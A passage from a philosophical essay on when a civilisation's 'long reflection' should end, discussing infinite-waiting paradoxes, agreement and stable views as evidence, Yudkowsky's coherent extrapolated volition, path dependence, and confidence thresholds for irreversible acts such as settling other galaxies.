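So far there has always been a best date to stop reflecting and act, because every year of waiting loses something. Suppose waiting lost nothing, because there was no danger and no galaxies were drifting away. On the slow curve, quality would be 0.6 after 1,000 years, 0.93 after 10,000 and 0.9992 after a million, but it would never reach 1. Whichever year people chose, they could do slightly better by waiting one more. If they always did, they would never act, and their reflection would be worth nothing.

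Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, describes a frustrating dilemma for altruists who want to do as much good as possible and face an infinite series of ever-better options. For example, if a trust earned 2 percent a year above inflation, and the need for its money never changed, the trustees could help 2 percent more people by waiting another year, and the same would be true every year after that. If they always waited, the trust would never help anyone.

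The long reflection avoids the simplest form of this problem because cosmic expansion imposes a steady loss. If quality has an upper limit, any steady loss, however small, creates a best date to stop. On the slow curve, a loss rate 100 times smaller than the real one would move that date from 2 million years to 20 million. But the problem can return if quality has no upper limit. A civilisation that could improve its plans by one part in a billion every year, forever, would gain five times what it lost to expansion and would never have a reason to stop. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that reasonable people may value outcomes without any upper limit, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

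People could follow Rawls's idea of a satisfactory plan and agree to stop when quality reached 99 percent of the maximum, which would take 79,000 years on the slow curve. The threshold is arbitrary, but by stopping there they would give up at most 1 percent. Landesman's trustees can't limit their loss this way. With 2 percent annual growth and no limit, they could do twice as much good by waiting another 35 years, and then twice as much again. Any amount they called satisfactory would be a tiny fraction of the good they could do by waiting long enough. They would still do more good by choosing an arbitrary date than by never choosing one.

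Another solution is for people to bind themselves in advance. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a puzzle called Satan's apple, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She will be expelled from Eden only if she eats infinitely many. Each slice is a small pleasure, and no single slice can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she has a reason to eat every slice, which would get her expelled. If Eve can commit beforehand to some large finite number, she can enjoy a great deal of apple and stay in Eden.

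Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reports that Arntzenius and colleagues defend standard decision theory by arguing that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves. Meacham argues that we should reject this claim, which would have surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. His objection matters in practice here because a civilisation is more like an Eve who cannot bind herself, and knowing that its decision rule was blameless would not help it much. People in year 5,000 could repeal a promise made in year 1, and if waiting still lost nothing, they would have the same reason to wait one more year as everybody before them.

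People might instead ask what later generations are likely to do. If they expected their successors always to wait, their choice would be between acting now and never acting, and they should act. If they expected a later generation to act, they should wait, because that generation would do better. So each generation should act only if none of its successors would. But the generations' expectations cannot all be correct. Suppose that the people of year 5,000 act because they believe, rightly, that nobody later would. If they had waited, the people of year 5,001 would have correctly believed the same thing and acted, which contradicts the belief held in year 5,000.

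*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* discusses both binding and solutions like this, in which people adjust their intentions as they deliberate, and allows that both may fail. Somebody may therefore have to pick a date that is not the best one and persuade later generations to keep to it. Where quality has an upper limit, picking the wrong date matters little. On the slow curve, with the actual rate of cosmic expansion and no other danger, stopping after 1 million or 4 million years instead of 2 million would lose only about 0.02 percent.

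## Agreement and stable views as signs that reflection is done

The cost-benefit rule depends on how far humanity's choice would fall short of the best one, which nobody can observe, but people can observe whether they agree and whether they are still changing their minds. In hoping for a consensus that later generations would share, Ord treats agreement as a sign that reflection is done. Agreement also gives people less reason to fight over the galaxies, even if they are all wrong. But people can also agree for reasons that have little to do with thinking well.

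### Agreement, stability and independence

People who say that a society's views have converged might mean that its members agree, that each member's view has stopped changing, or that groups with no contact have reached the same view. Any of these can happen without the others.

A society can agree on its values even if those values keep changing. If everyone adopted a new creed together every few generations, a poll in any given year would show near unanimity, but that agreement would be a poor basis for deciding what to do with the galaxy.

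Views can also be stable without agreement. Two religious communities may live side by side for centuries with few converts in either direction. Philosophers who spend their careers on ethics remain split among theories that judge acts by their results, theories based on duties, and theories based on character.

Separate groups can reach the same view and later abandon it. The Aztecs and the ancient Greeks never met, and both kept slaves. Their agreement was independent in that neither copied the other, but powerful people in both places had similar interests, which led them to the same convenient conclusion.

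Pressure to conform can produce both agreement and stable views. *Convergence and Compromise* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) gives an example. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone who knew only what Mormons think today might assume they had reasoned their way to that view. But a view that results from pressure can still be right. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pushed them to, and they were right to abolish it.

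After a century of debate about the same few theories, people might stop changing their minds because they were exhausted and had stopped listening, which can look like stability. Propaganda could imitate all three signs at once. A government that ran every school could make its citizens agree and keep them agreeing. If it also secretly wrote other countries' textbooks, people there would seem to have reached the same views independently.

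Even a suspicion that people are conforming greatly weakens their agreement as evidence. Suppose a view has an even chance of being right, and people who reason freely will come to agree on it 60 percent of the time if it is right and 10 percent of the time if it is wrong. Their agreement should then raise confidence in the view from 50 to 86 percent. Now suppose there is an even chance that their society punishes dissent, in which case they will agree on the view 90 percent of the time whether or not it is right. The same agreement would then justify only 60 percent confidence. It would also raise the probability that the society punishes dissent from 50 to 72 percent, because agreement is more common in such societies.

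### Measuring how much people still change their minds

Under one proposal, the long reflection would end when people agreed, with high confidence, on a single moral view or several compatible ones, and knew how to put them into practice. Failing that, it would end at reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together and further thought no longer changes them. Different people could reach different equilibria, provided that these were compatible, as they would be if one person wanted the Earth left wild and another wanted distant galaxies full of cities.

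People might reach neither agreement nor stable views. In that case they would track how much new information and other people's arguments were still changing anyone's mind, and would keep reflecting as long as the changes were substantial. They would also check how much new technology they could still expect and whether they had answered key questions, such as which things are conscious. If their views stayed incompatible, they would use a compromise that everyone had accepted in advance.

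Unlike a fixed number of years, the updating measure would suit both human debaters and much faster thinkers. But it needs careful design.

The share of people holding each view can stay constant while individuals keep changing their minds. Suppose 60 percent of people hold one view and 40 percent hold another. If 2 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second switch sides each year, the totals never change, although 2.4 percent of the population changes its mind every year. Surveyors would have to question the same people repeatedly to notice.

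A slow shift in one direction is harder to detect and may matter more. If one in a thousand holders of the first view switched to the second each year, nobody switched back, and children adopted their parents' views, the first group would shrink by 63 percent in 1,000 years. A yearly survey of 1,000 of them would typically find about one convert, few enough to dismiss as an error. A stopping rule based on annual change would therefore end the reflection while a large shift in views was still under way.

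A society's values can also change when individuals' values don't. Suppose everyone settled their values by the age of 30 and kept them for life, but each generation settled on slightly different values from its parents. Everyone over 30 would be in reflective equilibrium, yet the society's values could drift arbitrarily far over many generations. For a long reflection, the measure of stability should therefore compare generations as well as follow people through their lives.

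People may also keep changing their minds forever without learning anything, if their views are wandering at random. Someone who takes 100 equal steps in random directions ends up only about 10 steps from where they began, compared with 100 if they walk in a straight line. So it would help to record how far opinion has moved from its starting point, and whether people who changed their minds later changed them back.

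Stable views are little evidence that reflection is done if nothing has tested them. People who hear no new arguments, or meet only those who agree with them, will not change their minds. A society that wanted to know whether its views had settled would need to seek out the best critics of those views, give them a wide audience, and see whether people changed their minds. It would also have to disregard changes that affected no pending choice.

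People might also manipulate the measure once it determined when the restraint would end. Someone eager to launch ships could hide any change of mind, and someone who wanted the restraint to last could fake one every few years. Secret surveys would reduce the temptation to impress other people, but not the temptation to influence the result.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a superintelligence should predict humanity's conclusions instead of waiting for people to reach them. It would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It would then act where these predicted wishes agreed.

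In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Predicting what Fred would want after years of moral and intellectual growth is much harder, and Yudkowsky describes three ways in which the prediction can be unclear:

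- **Spread** is unpredictability. Fred might want a banana tomorrow or might not, depending on things that nobody can know or calculate.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

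Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them. They are still useful for thinking about a reflection that people carry out themselves, because a simple count of opinions doesn't measure any of the three. Spread is high if a society agrees to settle the galaxy this year but a slightly different debate would have led it to stay at home. Muddle is high if the society is bound to regret either choice. Distance is high if its members in year 5,000 agree on something that nobody in year 1 could have understood.

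Distance is the hardest to judge from inside a real reflection. The people of year 5,000 would find their own views clear, since they or their ancestors would have taken every step. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests comparing later values with those of people in 2026. If almost everyone came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology might have taken over. But the commenter admits that past civilisations using the same safeguard might have required wives to obey their husbands forever. Great distance is therefore a good reason to re-examine the steps rather than reject the conclusion outright.

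In Yudkowsky's account, agreement counts for more when people hold the shared view firmly and have thought it through. He did not want a majority vote, and a weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. He also thought opposition should block an action more easily than support can authorise one.

Yudkowsky also required more agreement for steering humanity towards a specific future than for preventing a specific mistake. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that humanity's distant successors will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

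For the long reflection, this suggests that filling the galaxies according to one plan would need very strong agreement, while forbidding one cruel use of them would need much less. This does not imply that a few objectors should be able to prolong the whole restraint on settlement, because Yudkowsky lowers the required agreement when people want to avoid a narrow set of futures, and a permanent ban on settlement would rule out an enormous number of them.

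Agreement remains a central requirement in later summaries. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a superintelligence that would do what most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want. For instance, nearly all of them might want to avoid becoming paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else. In *CEV*, an online discussion of the idea, one participant objects that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes", because people's visions of their ideal selves differ more than their everyday wishes do. The participant would instead find what people have in common first and extrapolate from that.

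That order would produce agreement more easily, but it could discard valuable minority views before anyone had developed them. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a search for common ground would have discarded the abolitionists' view. Under Yudkowsky's own order, people might instead grow so far apart that little common ground remains. In that case, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely, with the AI suspending itself or asking its programmers for help.

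### From agreement to truth

If there are moral facts, agreement might show that people have found them. In the 2018 podcast interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill hoped that extremely well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they did not, he said, he would be more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. Spelled out in full, the argument from convergence to truth goes roughly like this:

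1. If there is a correct moral view, people who reflect long and well will probably converge on it.
2. If there is no correct moral view, they will probably not converge.
3. They have reflected long and well, and they have converged.
4. So there is probably a correct moral view, and they have probably found it.

MacAskill's remark relies on the first premise. If a correct view would lead people to agree, their failure to agree is evidence that there is no correct view. But that evidence is weak if the subject is very hard, since moral questions might have answers that no one who asks them can find.

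The second premise is less secure. Human beings evolved from the same ancestors and like many of the same things. Nearly all of them enjoy sugar, but this doesn't show that sugar has value independent of human tastes. People might agree after reflection for the same reason, because it leads them back to preferences they already shared.

Convergence is weaker evidence of a correct view the more likely people are to converge without one. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a correct view exists, and that people converge 70 percent of the time if it does and 20 percent of the time if it does not. Convergence then raises the probability of a correct view to 78 percent, and failure to converge lowers it to 27 percent. If shared human nature would make people converge half the time even without a correct view, the probabilities become 58 and 38 percent, and MacAskill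 would learn much less from either result.

The argument must also show that people have found the correct view, not just that one exists. If one exists but people converge on a different view one time in five, the 78 percent falls to 62 percent. Wei Dai lists Objectivism and dialectical materialism as examples of plausible-sounding philosophies that can lead people astray, and a more persuasive one could lead everyone to the same wrong view.

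The people who agree may also all benefit from the same mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in the Forethought essay, observe that much moral progress happened because oppressed groups organised, protested and argued for themselves. Humans slaughter around 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot do any of this. People might also design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. A consensus among everyone able to speak would be little evidence about whether such beings had been treated well, and another thousand years of debate would not fix this, because the chickens still could not take part.

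Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still use a version of the argument. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that a sceptic can replace the idea of the correct view with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. On this reading, each person could have a different correct view, so disagreement would not show that anyone had made a mistake. Agreement would show that people's ideal preferences were alike, which would be very useful for living together.

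### When the route decides the result

The sceptic's version assumes that a person has one set of preferences for reflection to uncover. Path dependence, where a result depends on the order or manner in which it was reached, threatens this assumption. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* asks whether somebody who wanted to solve ethics should begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. Whatever they read first will affect how they understand the rest, and even a perfect memory would not ensure that they considered every idea fairly.

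A standard example from probability theory shows how views can become stable at a point set by chance. Suppose a reader is equally drawn to two philosophical traditions, and each book she reads makes her more likely to choose the next from the same tradition. An urn with one red ball and one blue, one for each tradition, can represent her choices. She draws a ball at random, reads a book from that tradition, then returns the ball with another of the same colour. After 1,000 books, one more can change the share of red balls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so by any measure of updating she has finished.

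But her final share of red is about equally likely to be anywhere from almost none to almost all. Two readers who started out identical and followed the same rule would end up within ten percentage points of each other only about 19 percent of the time. Both would have good reason to report that further reading had stopped changing their minds, even though neither had discovered which tradition was better.

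The coloured-ball example leaves out the force of real arguments. If one tradition contained a plain mistake, a careful reader might notice it whichever tradition she had read first. The example therefore applies best to questions on which neither side is making an identifiable mistake, and those may be the very questions that remain after centuries of reflection. People could test for path dependence by having separate groups study the same material in different orders. If the groups reached different conclusions, stability within each group would be much weaker evidence that the reflection was done.

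Asking people whether they approve of how they reached their views would not settle the matter, because the process itself may have produced their approval, just as the drug against sadness may make people glad they took it. Someone who spent ten years in a monastery might be grateful to have learned the worth of silence there, but might have been just as grateful to have learned the worth of courage in an army.

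A related objection is that many people's values may be undefined on the questions that a long reflection is supposed to answer. For example, everything about a person's character, beliefs and experience might fit several different views about how many people there should be, and favour none of them. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* says that humans have values that work in familiar circumstances and must construct new ones when they leave those circumstances. A third points out that a person can want something, enjoy it or approve of it afterwards without doing the other two. Many people approve of exercise without enjoying it. Reflection might make all three attitudes completely stable without revealing which should guide a civilisation.

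For people in this position, having stable views is partly a decision. Somebody who keeps an open mind and waits for the right answer to become obvious may wait forever, because more information may not make any answer feel compelling. At some point they have to commit to a principle and stop treating it as open. The updating measure will then fall to zero because they decided to stop, not because they discovered a reason to.

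That may be acceptable if they could live with any of the remaining options. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that a good process should reject slavery and stay out of cults, while its exact degree of libertarianism might not matter. If many different routes of reflection lead people to reject slavery, they can be fairly confident in rejecting it, even if the same routes lead to different views on taxation. Agreement across routes could therefore settle some questions long before others, which fits Ord's proposal to approve irreversible acts one at a time. People who share no conclusions about how to use distant galaxies may still find that nearly every route supports ending poverty.

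### Good things that exclude each other

People might also disagree forever because more than one of them is right. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that genuine values can conflict and that no single pattern unites them. Stocker's example is the Classical and Christian traditions, which did the most to form Western culture. Both praise things that are plainly good, but in two thousand years nobody has built a state on the Classical ideal without systematically breaking Christian rules. The Classical tradition is also divided. Athens offered broad citizenship and freedom from interference, while Sparta offered a shared discipline with compulsory military service, and no city could fully have both.

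If Berlin was right, MacAskill's inference from disagreement has to allow for another possibility. People who fail to converge might be in a world with no moral facts, or in one with several, none of which outranks the others. They would have learned all there was to learn, and their disagreement would not mean they should keep reflecting.

Stocker accepts that all value systems may share something, such as the Golden Rule of treating others as you would wish to be treated. He thinks this is too basic to determine how a civilisation should organise itself, and he is probably right. Two societies could follow the Golden Rule and still disagree about whether to fill a galaxy with monks or athletes.

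The scale of the choice weakens his objection, though, because many values that exclude each other in one place can coexist in different places. Athens and Sparta could each have a million galaxies. People might therefore agree on an arrangement without agreeing on an ideal. The conflict remains when one group cannot accept what another does anywhere. Sparta depended on the forced labour of the helots, and an opponent of slavery would object to that however far away it happened.

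### How likely convergence is

MacAskill hoped for convergence in 2018, but by 2025, in the Forethought essay, he and Moorhouse no longer expected enough of it to produce a very good future on its own. They ask whether most people with power would come to see accurately what is good and be motivated to pursue it. All of these conditions matter for ending a reflection, because a civilisation could agree about the good and be mistaken, or know what is good and prefer to do something else. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought such convergence so likely that even a global dictator who reflected and acted on the result would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal future.

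The two philosophers disagree, and first explain why present agreement is a poor guide. People with very different values all want health, wealth and freedom, because these help with almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can support the same hospitals. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the two will have to decide what health and wealth are for. The first may then want to create beings in unchanging bliss with hardly any desires, which the second may consider nearly worthless. People deciding whether they agree enough to stop reflecting should therefore give little weight to agreement about hospitals. Asking them about the choices they would face after solving every practical problem would be more informative.

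MacAskill and Moorhouse also find little reassurance in past moral progress. The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across many countries, finds that industrial societies tend to become more secular and later put more weight on self-expression. They suggest several possible reasons, including historical luck, the economic advantages of liberal societies, and the pressure to get along with trading partners. None of these reasons implies that the trend will continue in a very different world. People also judge past changes by the values those changes gave them, so the most recent generation will see the record as progress.

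By other standards, some of the changes were for the worse. A utilitarian who thinks it is good to create happy people might regret that families became smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if American women had kept having at least four children on average, the country would now have more than a billion people. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and it now kills over 70 billion land animals a year.

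They also argue that humanity has reflected too little for its disagreements to show. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, and would correct many factual and logical errors. It could settle a dispute about euthanasia between people who disagree only about its effects on society, but it would not give people the same starting points or the same idea of how to reflect.

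The walking analogy assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. Suppose instead that before each random step, something about the subject or about human nature moves each person a tenth of the way back to a common centre. The table compares people's typical distance from the centre, in steps, if everyone starts there and moves along a single line.

| Steps taken | Nothing draws people together | Something draws people together |
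|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.3 |

Even a modest pull toward shared views would keep people close together however long they reflected, while without one they would keep moving apart. After five steps of reflection the two cases look almost the same, so we cannot tell from today's level of agreement which case we are in. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that this level of agreement is weak evidence for eventual convergence, but it is also weak evidence against convergence for the same reason.

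In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10 percent and then settled on 5 to 10 percent. The main reason for hope is that only some people may need to find the right view, if they can bargain with the rest. If this is correct, a civilisation that refused to act until everyone agreed would probably wait forever, and could miss a good result that needed only partial agreement.

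### What short exercises can show

Researchers have studied discussions lasting hours or days, though nobody has observed a reflection lasting centuries. In a deliberative poll, organisers bring together a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings, and let them question experts and talk in small moderated groups. The organisers ask participants the same questions before and after this process. Participants often change their minds, and opponents sometimes move closer together. But psychologists who study group polarisation have found that people who start out on the same side often finish a discussion with a more extreme version of their original view.

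These findings suggest that the level of agreement depends partly on who takes part and how they talk. The organisers of a long reflection could therefore raise or lower agreement by mixing the groups differently, even if nobody found a better argument. Before treating agreement as a reason to stop, people would want to know whether it lasted under different moderators, with different briefings and in different groups.

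Short exercises are good at exposing this kind of fragility. Suppose researchers randomly assigned some groups to read about animal suffering before human poverty and others to read about poverty first. If the groups reached different conclusions by the end of a weekend, that would be direct evidence of path dependence, and there would be little reason to assume a longer discussion would remove it. Organisers could also question participants again years later, to see whether any changes in their views had lasted or faded once they went home to their friends.

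Agreement in such an experiment would be harder to interpret. A weekend corresponds to the first few steps in the table, when people whose views will eventually diverge look much like people whose views will stay close. The participants also share a language, a century and usually a country. They mostly discuss policies, such as taxes or immigration, on which they can agree for different reasons, and they don't have to live under what they recommend. Members of a long reflection would have children who inherited their conclusions without hearing the arguments, and they might modify their own minds. A longer series of exercises, with groups kept apart for decades and then brought together, would be a better test, although it would still cover only the beginning of a reflection meant to last thousands of years.

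## How sure is sure enough

A society can agree about its values for centuries and still be wrong. Before acting on that agreement, its members need some idea of how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Ord asks for sufficient confidence before each irreversible act without giving a number, but the stakes of each act determine what the number should be.

Suppose the act gains G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong, and people have a credence of p that it is right. On average, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L. That is better than never acting when

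p > L ÷ (L + G).

If a mistake loses nine times as much as success gains, people should act only if they are more than 90 percent sure. If the loss and the gain are equal, anything over 50 percent is enough. If people could undo the act with almost no loss, the threshold is close to zero.

People who can act later should set the threshold higher, because waiting lets them act with better information. Suppose the loss is still nine times the gain, and one more inquiry would show for certain whether the act is right but would delay it enough to reduce the gain by 5 percent. Acting at once is then better only if people are already more than 99.4 percent sure. If the inquiry were right only 90 percent of the time, the threshold would still be about 98.2 percent. A society that was 95 percent sure should therefore wait, unless this were its last chance to act.

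These figures refer to confidence in an act, which can differ a great deal from confidence in a moral theory. People might give 50 percent to one theory, 30 percent to another and 15 percent to a third. If all three approve of the same act, people can be at least 95 percent sure of the act while being only 50 percent sure of the theory they favour most. Confidence in a detailed plan, however, can be much lower than confidence in each claim behind it. If a plan depends on ten independent claims and people are 99 percent sure of each, they should be only about 90 percent sure of the plan, or about 82 percent if it depends on twenty. Ord asks for confidence only in the broad shape of the goal, which is easier to reach partly because a broad shape depends on fewer claims.

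### Feeling sure and being right

The threshold concerns how often people are right, but all they can consult directly is how sure they feel. People are well calibrated if the claims they hold with 95 percent confidence turn out to be true 95 percent of the time. Well-calibrated people who acted at that level of confidence, with L still nine times G, would gain 0.95G − 0.05 × 9G = 0.5G on average. If people who report 95 percent are in fact right only 70 percent of the time, the average is

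0.7G − 0.3 × 9G = −2G.

They would expect to gain by acting but would lose four times that amount. Even a suspicion of this should hold them back. If there is a one in five chance that they are overconfident, their 95 percent confidence should count as only 90 percent, which is exactly the threshold for acting rather than never acting.

Underconfidence also leads to losses. People who report 85 percent confidence but are right 95 percent of the time will pass up an act worth 0.5G. That is a quarter of what the overconfident group loses, and they can usually change their minds later.

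Requiring more confidence helps a society that distrusts its own judgement only if people who report 99 percent confidence are right more often than people who report 95 percent, and they may not be. Some people are surer than others by temperament, and a view can feel certain because nobody has challenged it lately. High thresholds are also hard to check. A record of 29 similar judgements without a mistake would be good evidence that people were right at least 90 percent of the time. Equally good evidence that they were right at least 99.4 percent of the time would take about 500 judgements without a mistake, and a society considering its first irreversible act has no record of comparable acts to check.

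### Dai's case for overconfidence

The human flaws that Dai lists in *The Long (Self-)Correction* include being bad at philosophy and not realising it, despite what he considers overwhelming evidence. These two are especially dangerous together, because people who knew they were bad at philosophy could keep the restraint in place while they improved. He fears that collective overconfidence might instead lead people to end the reflection early. He would count that as a possible existential risk, because it could permanently destroy humanity's potential even if nobody died.

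Dai's examples of such overconfidence are FTX and the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder had meant to give his fortune away. The institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, hoped to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone built a hostile one. Dai thinks both tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own philosophical and strategic competence for granted. Commenters disputed both cases. One thought FTX looked like fraud and bad incentives, and added that competence varies so much between people that a claim about humans in general obscures important differences. Another argued that anyone who condemns the institute's plan has to explain why less careful developers would not have raced ahead anyway.

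Two organisations from one small intellectual circle are weak evidence about humanity, and in the case of FTX it is hard to separate bad philosophy from ordinary dishonesty. Disagreement among philosophers would support Dai better. If moral philosophers were divided equally among three incompatible theories, and each was 90 percent sure of their own, at most a third of them could be right. An outsider could see that they were badly overconfident without knowing any moral philosophy. Real philosophers may be more modest than this, but researchers could ask them how sure they are.

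Ord's doubt about what "bad at philosophy" means is fair, and the same test helps with it. Humans might fall short of an ideal thinker, or do worse at philosophy than at chemistry, but a civilisation could not use either comparison to decide when to stop reflecting. For that decision, it is enough to ask whether people are wrong much more often than they expect to be, which is a clear question that people can test in some cases.

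Ord's larger reason for optimism is the long record of moral progress. That record is good evidence that people eventually find some of their mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they ever knew how many were left. Most of the great reforms overturned something that respectable people had been sure of, so the same record gives Dai a reason to distrust anyone who announces that moral reflection is complete.

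Overconfidence may well build up slowly, as Ord expects traps to do, but it is an unusually hard trap to notice from inside. It could also lead to a quick decision, such as a society approving the launch in an afternoon after growing too sure of itself over 500 years.

People have some sense of when they are going wrong. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many highly intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes evidence that they half notice the problem, since they take longer and feel less sure of being right than on versions of such puzzles without a tempting wrong answer. If something similar happens in ethics, unease about a popular conclusion may be worth recording even when nobody can say what is wrong with it. But anyone who doubts the 10-cent answer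 can add up the prices and get $1.20, and ethics has few checks that quick.

### Tests that do not depend on feeling finished

Institutions often guard against their own mistakes by deciding in advance how to handle cases. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, describes how people who know they may err adopt rules, presumptions and standards instead of weighing each case afresh. A civilisation could presume that its reflection is unfinished until it has evidence to the contrary other than its own sense of certainty.

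Outside critics could supply some of that evidence, and the overlap between their findings can suggest how much they have missed. Suppose two teams separately look for mistakes in the case for settling the galaxy. The first finds 20, and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. Since the second team found half of the mistakes that the first team found, it probably found about half of all the mistakes, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. Software engineers use this method to estimate how many faults are left in a program.

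The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of mistake, which could happen because nearly all humans share the flaws Dai lists. Any human critic is likely to share them too, but some critics are further outside a particular consensus because they grew up in another tradition or would gain nothing from the launch. A society could also plant a few known errors in the argument to see whether its critics catch them. If the critics missed half of the planted errors, their failure to find others would be weak evidence that there are none.

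A society can use its record of past reversals to correct roughly for overconfidence. If it declared 20 moral questions settled with 95 percent confidence and later reversed itself on 6 of them, it should treat its next 95 percent as closer to 70. The true error rate could be higher, since the record includes only the mistakes people found, or lower, since some of the reversals may themselves have been mistakes. The record also reflects the judgment of earlier people, who may have reasoned worse.

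People could improve on this by predicting their own reversals. Each generation would estimate how likely each settled view was to survive another century, and later generations would score the predictions. A view can survive without being true, but if later generations kept abandoning views given a 95 percent chance of surviving, that would be a clear warning of overconfidence, even if nobody knew the moral truth.

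One commenter on Dai's post, who thinks morality is a product of evolution with no true theory behind it, wanted to replace the complaint that humans lack a workable moral framework with a list of specific questions to answer before doing anything irreversible. The commenter expected the list to be much shorter than Dai's account of human flaws suggests, and easier to argue about. For settlement, the list might include whether digital minds can suffer, how distant settlements would avoid war, and whether anyone could stop a settlement that turned cruel.

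The original list of questions will probably leave out something important, so later generations must be able to add to it. But then anyone who wants to prevent settlement can keep adding questions. One way to limit this is to require each new question to come with two possible answers that would lead to different choices. If the act looks right under every plausible answer, people can go ahead without knowing which is correct. Somebody still has to judge when a question has been answered, but critics can challenge a specific claim, such as one about digital minds, far more easily than a general feeling that humanity is ready.

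Another commenter asked how anybody will know when humans are safe. A reply suggested building a mathematical model of the tension between technology and people's ability to control it, testing it against historical events, and calling humans safe once the model showed a system that was stable or merely oscillating. Even a successful model would measure the wrong thing here, because some slave-owning societies were stable for centuries, and a civilisation could control its technology perfectly while using it for something dreadful. One commenter had suspected that the answer would be "never" and thought this made the whole idea a non-starter.

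### Deciding how to decide

Deciding whether the critics have looked hard enough and whether the list is long enough also takes deliberation, and someone has to decide when to end that too. Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether this creates a regress, in which every decision needs an earlier decision about how to make it. People do stop somewhere in daily life. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, sees the difficulty as explaining what would make it rational to stop at one finite point when a further question is always available.

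The economist Barton Lipman analyzed the regress mathematically in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). The paper begins with a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard theory requires the person to work out the digit, since it follows from what they already know, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

In Lipman's example, a person chooses between $100 and a gamble that pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. The person can see the number but can't easily tell whether it is prime. If they think the two possibilities are equally likely, they should be willing to pay up to $50 to find out, because knowing would raise the expected prize from $100 to $150. But they might not know how hard the calculation is, so they might consider buying a book of methods first,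 and then wonder how to choose the book.

Lipman treats all these ways of thinking further as options alongside the two prizes. Adding them creates new uncertainty and new ways to reduce it, so the list of options keeps growing. He proves that if one extends the list far enough, in general beyond any ordinary infinite sequence, it eventually contains every available way of resolving doubts about its own items. The person then takes whichever option looks best. The theorist builds the list, so the person never has to think through the infinite sequence.

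For a long reflection, this means comparing "launch now", "reflect for another century" and "spend ten years considering whether to reflect for another century" on the same terms. Questions about how to decide do not automatically come first. Spending the ten years makes sense only if it seems likely to lead to something better than either of the other options would.

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* questions models like Lipman's on the grounds that the problems they describe stop resembling any that a limited thinker faces. Each level is harder to solve than the one before and soon adds little. A more basic limit is that Lipman's chooser takes what seems best, and Lipman allows that people's perceptions may be totally inaccurate. His proof shows how a person could be consistent in stopping, but this would not reassure Dai, since an overconfident society could also be perfectly consistent.

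The regress need not take much time, because less usually depends on each further level. In the earlier model, with a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 and the exponential curve, the best time to stop was after about 2,200 years. Stopping 400 years too early or too late would lose less than 1 percent of the value, so a long inquiry into the exact date would gain little, and an inquiry into how to run that inquiry would gain even less. If each level deserved a tenth of the time of the one below, 1,000 years of ethics would call for 100 years on when to stop, 10 years on how to decide that, and so on. The infinite series adds up to about 1,111 years.

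That calculation assumes that people know the hazard rate and the learning curve. If they badly misjudged how much they had left to learn, they could be off by thousands of years, and they would probably make the same misjudgement at the higher levels.

### Settling for good enough

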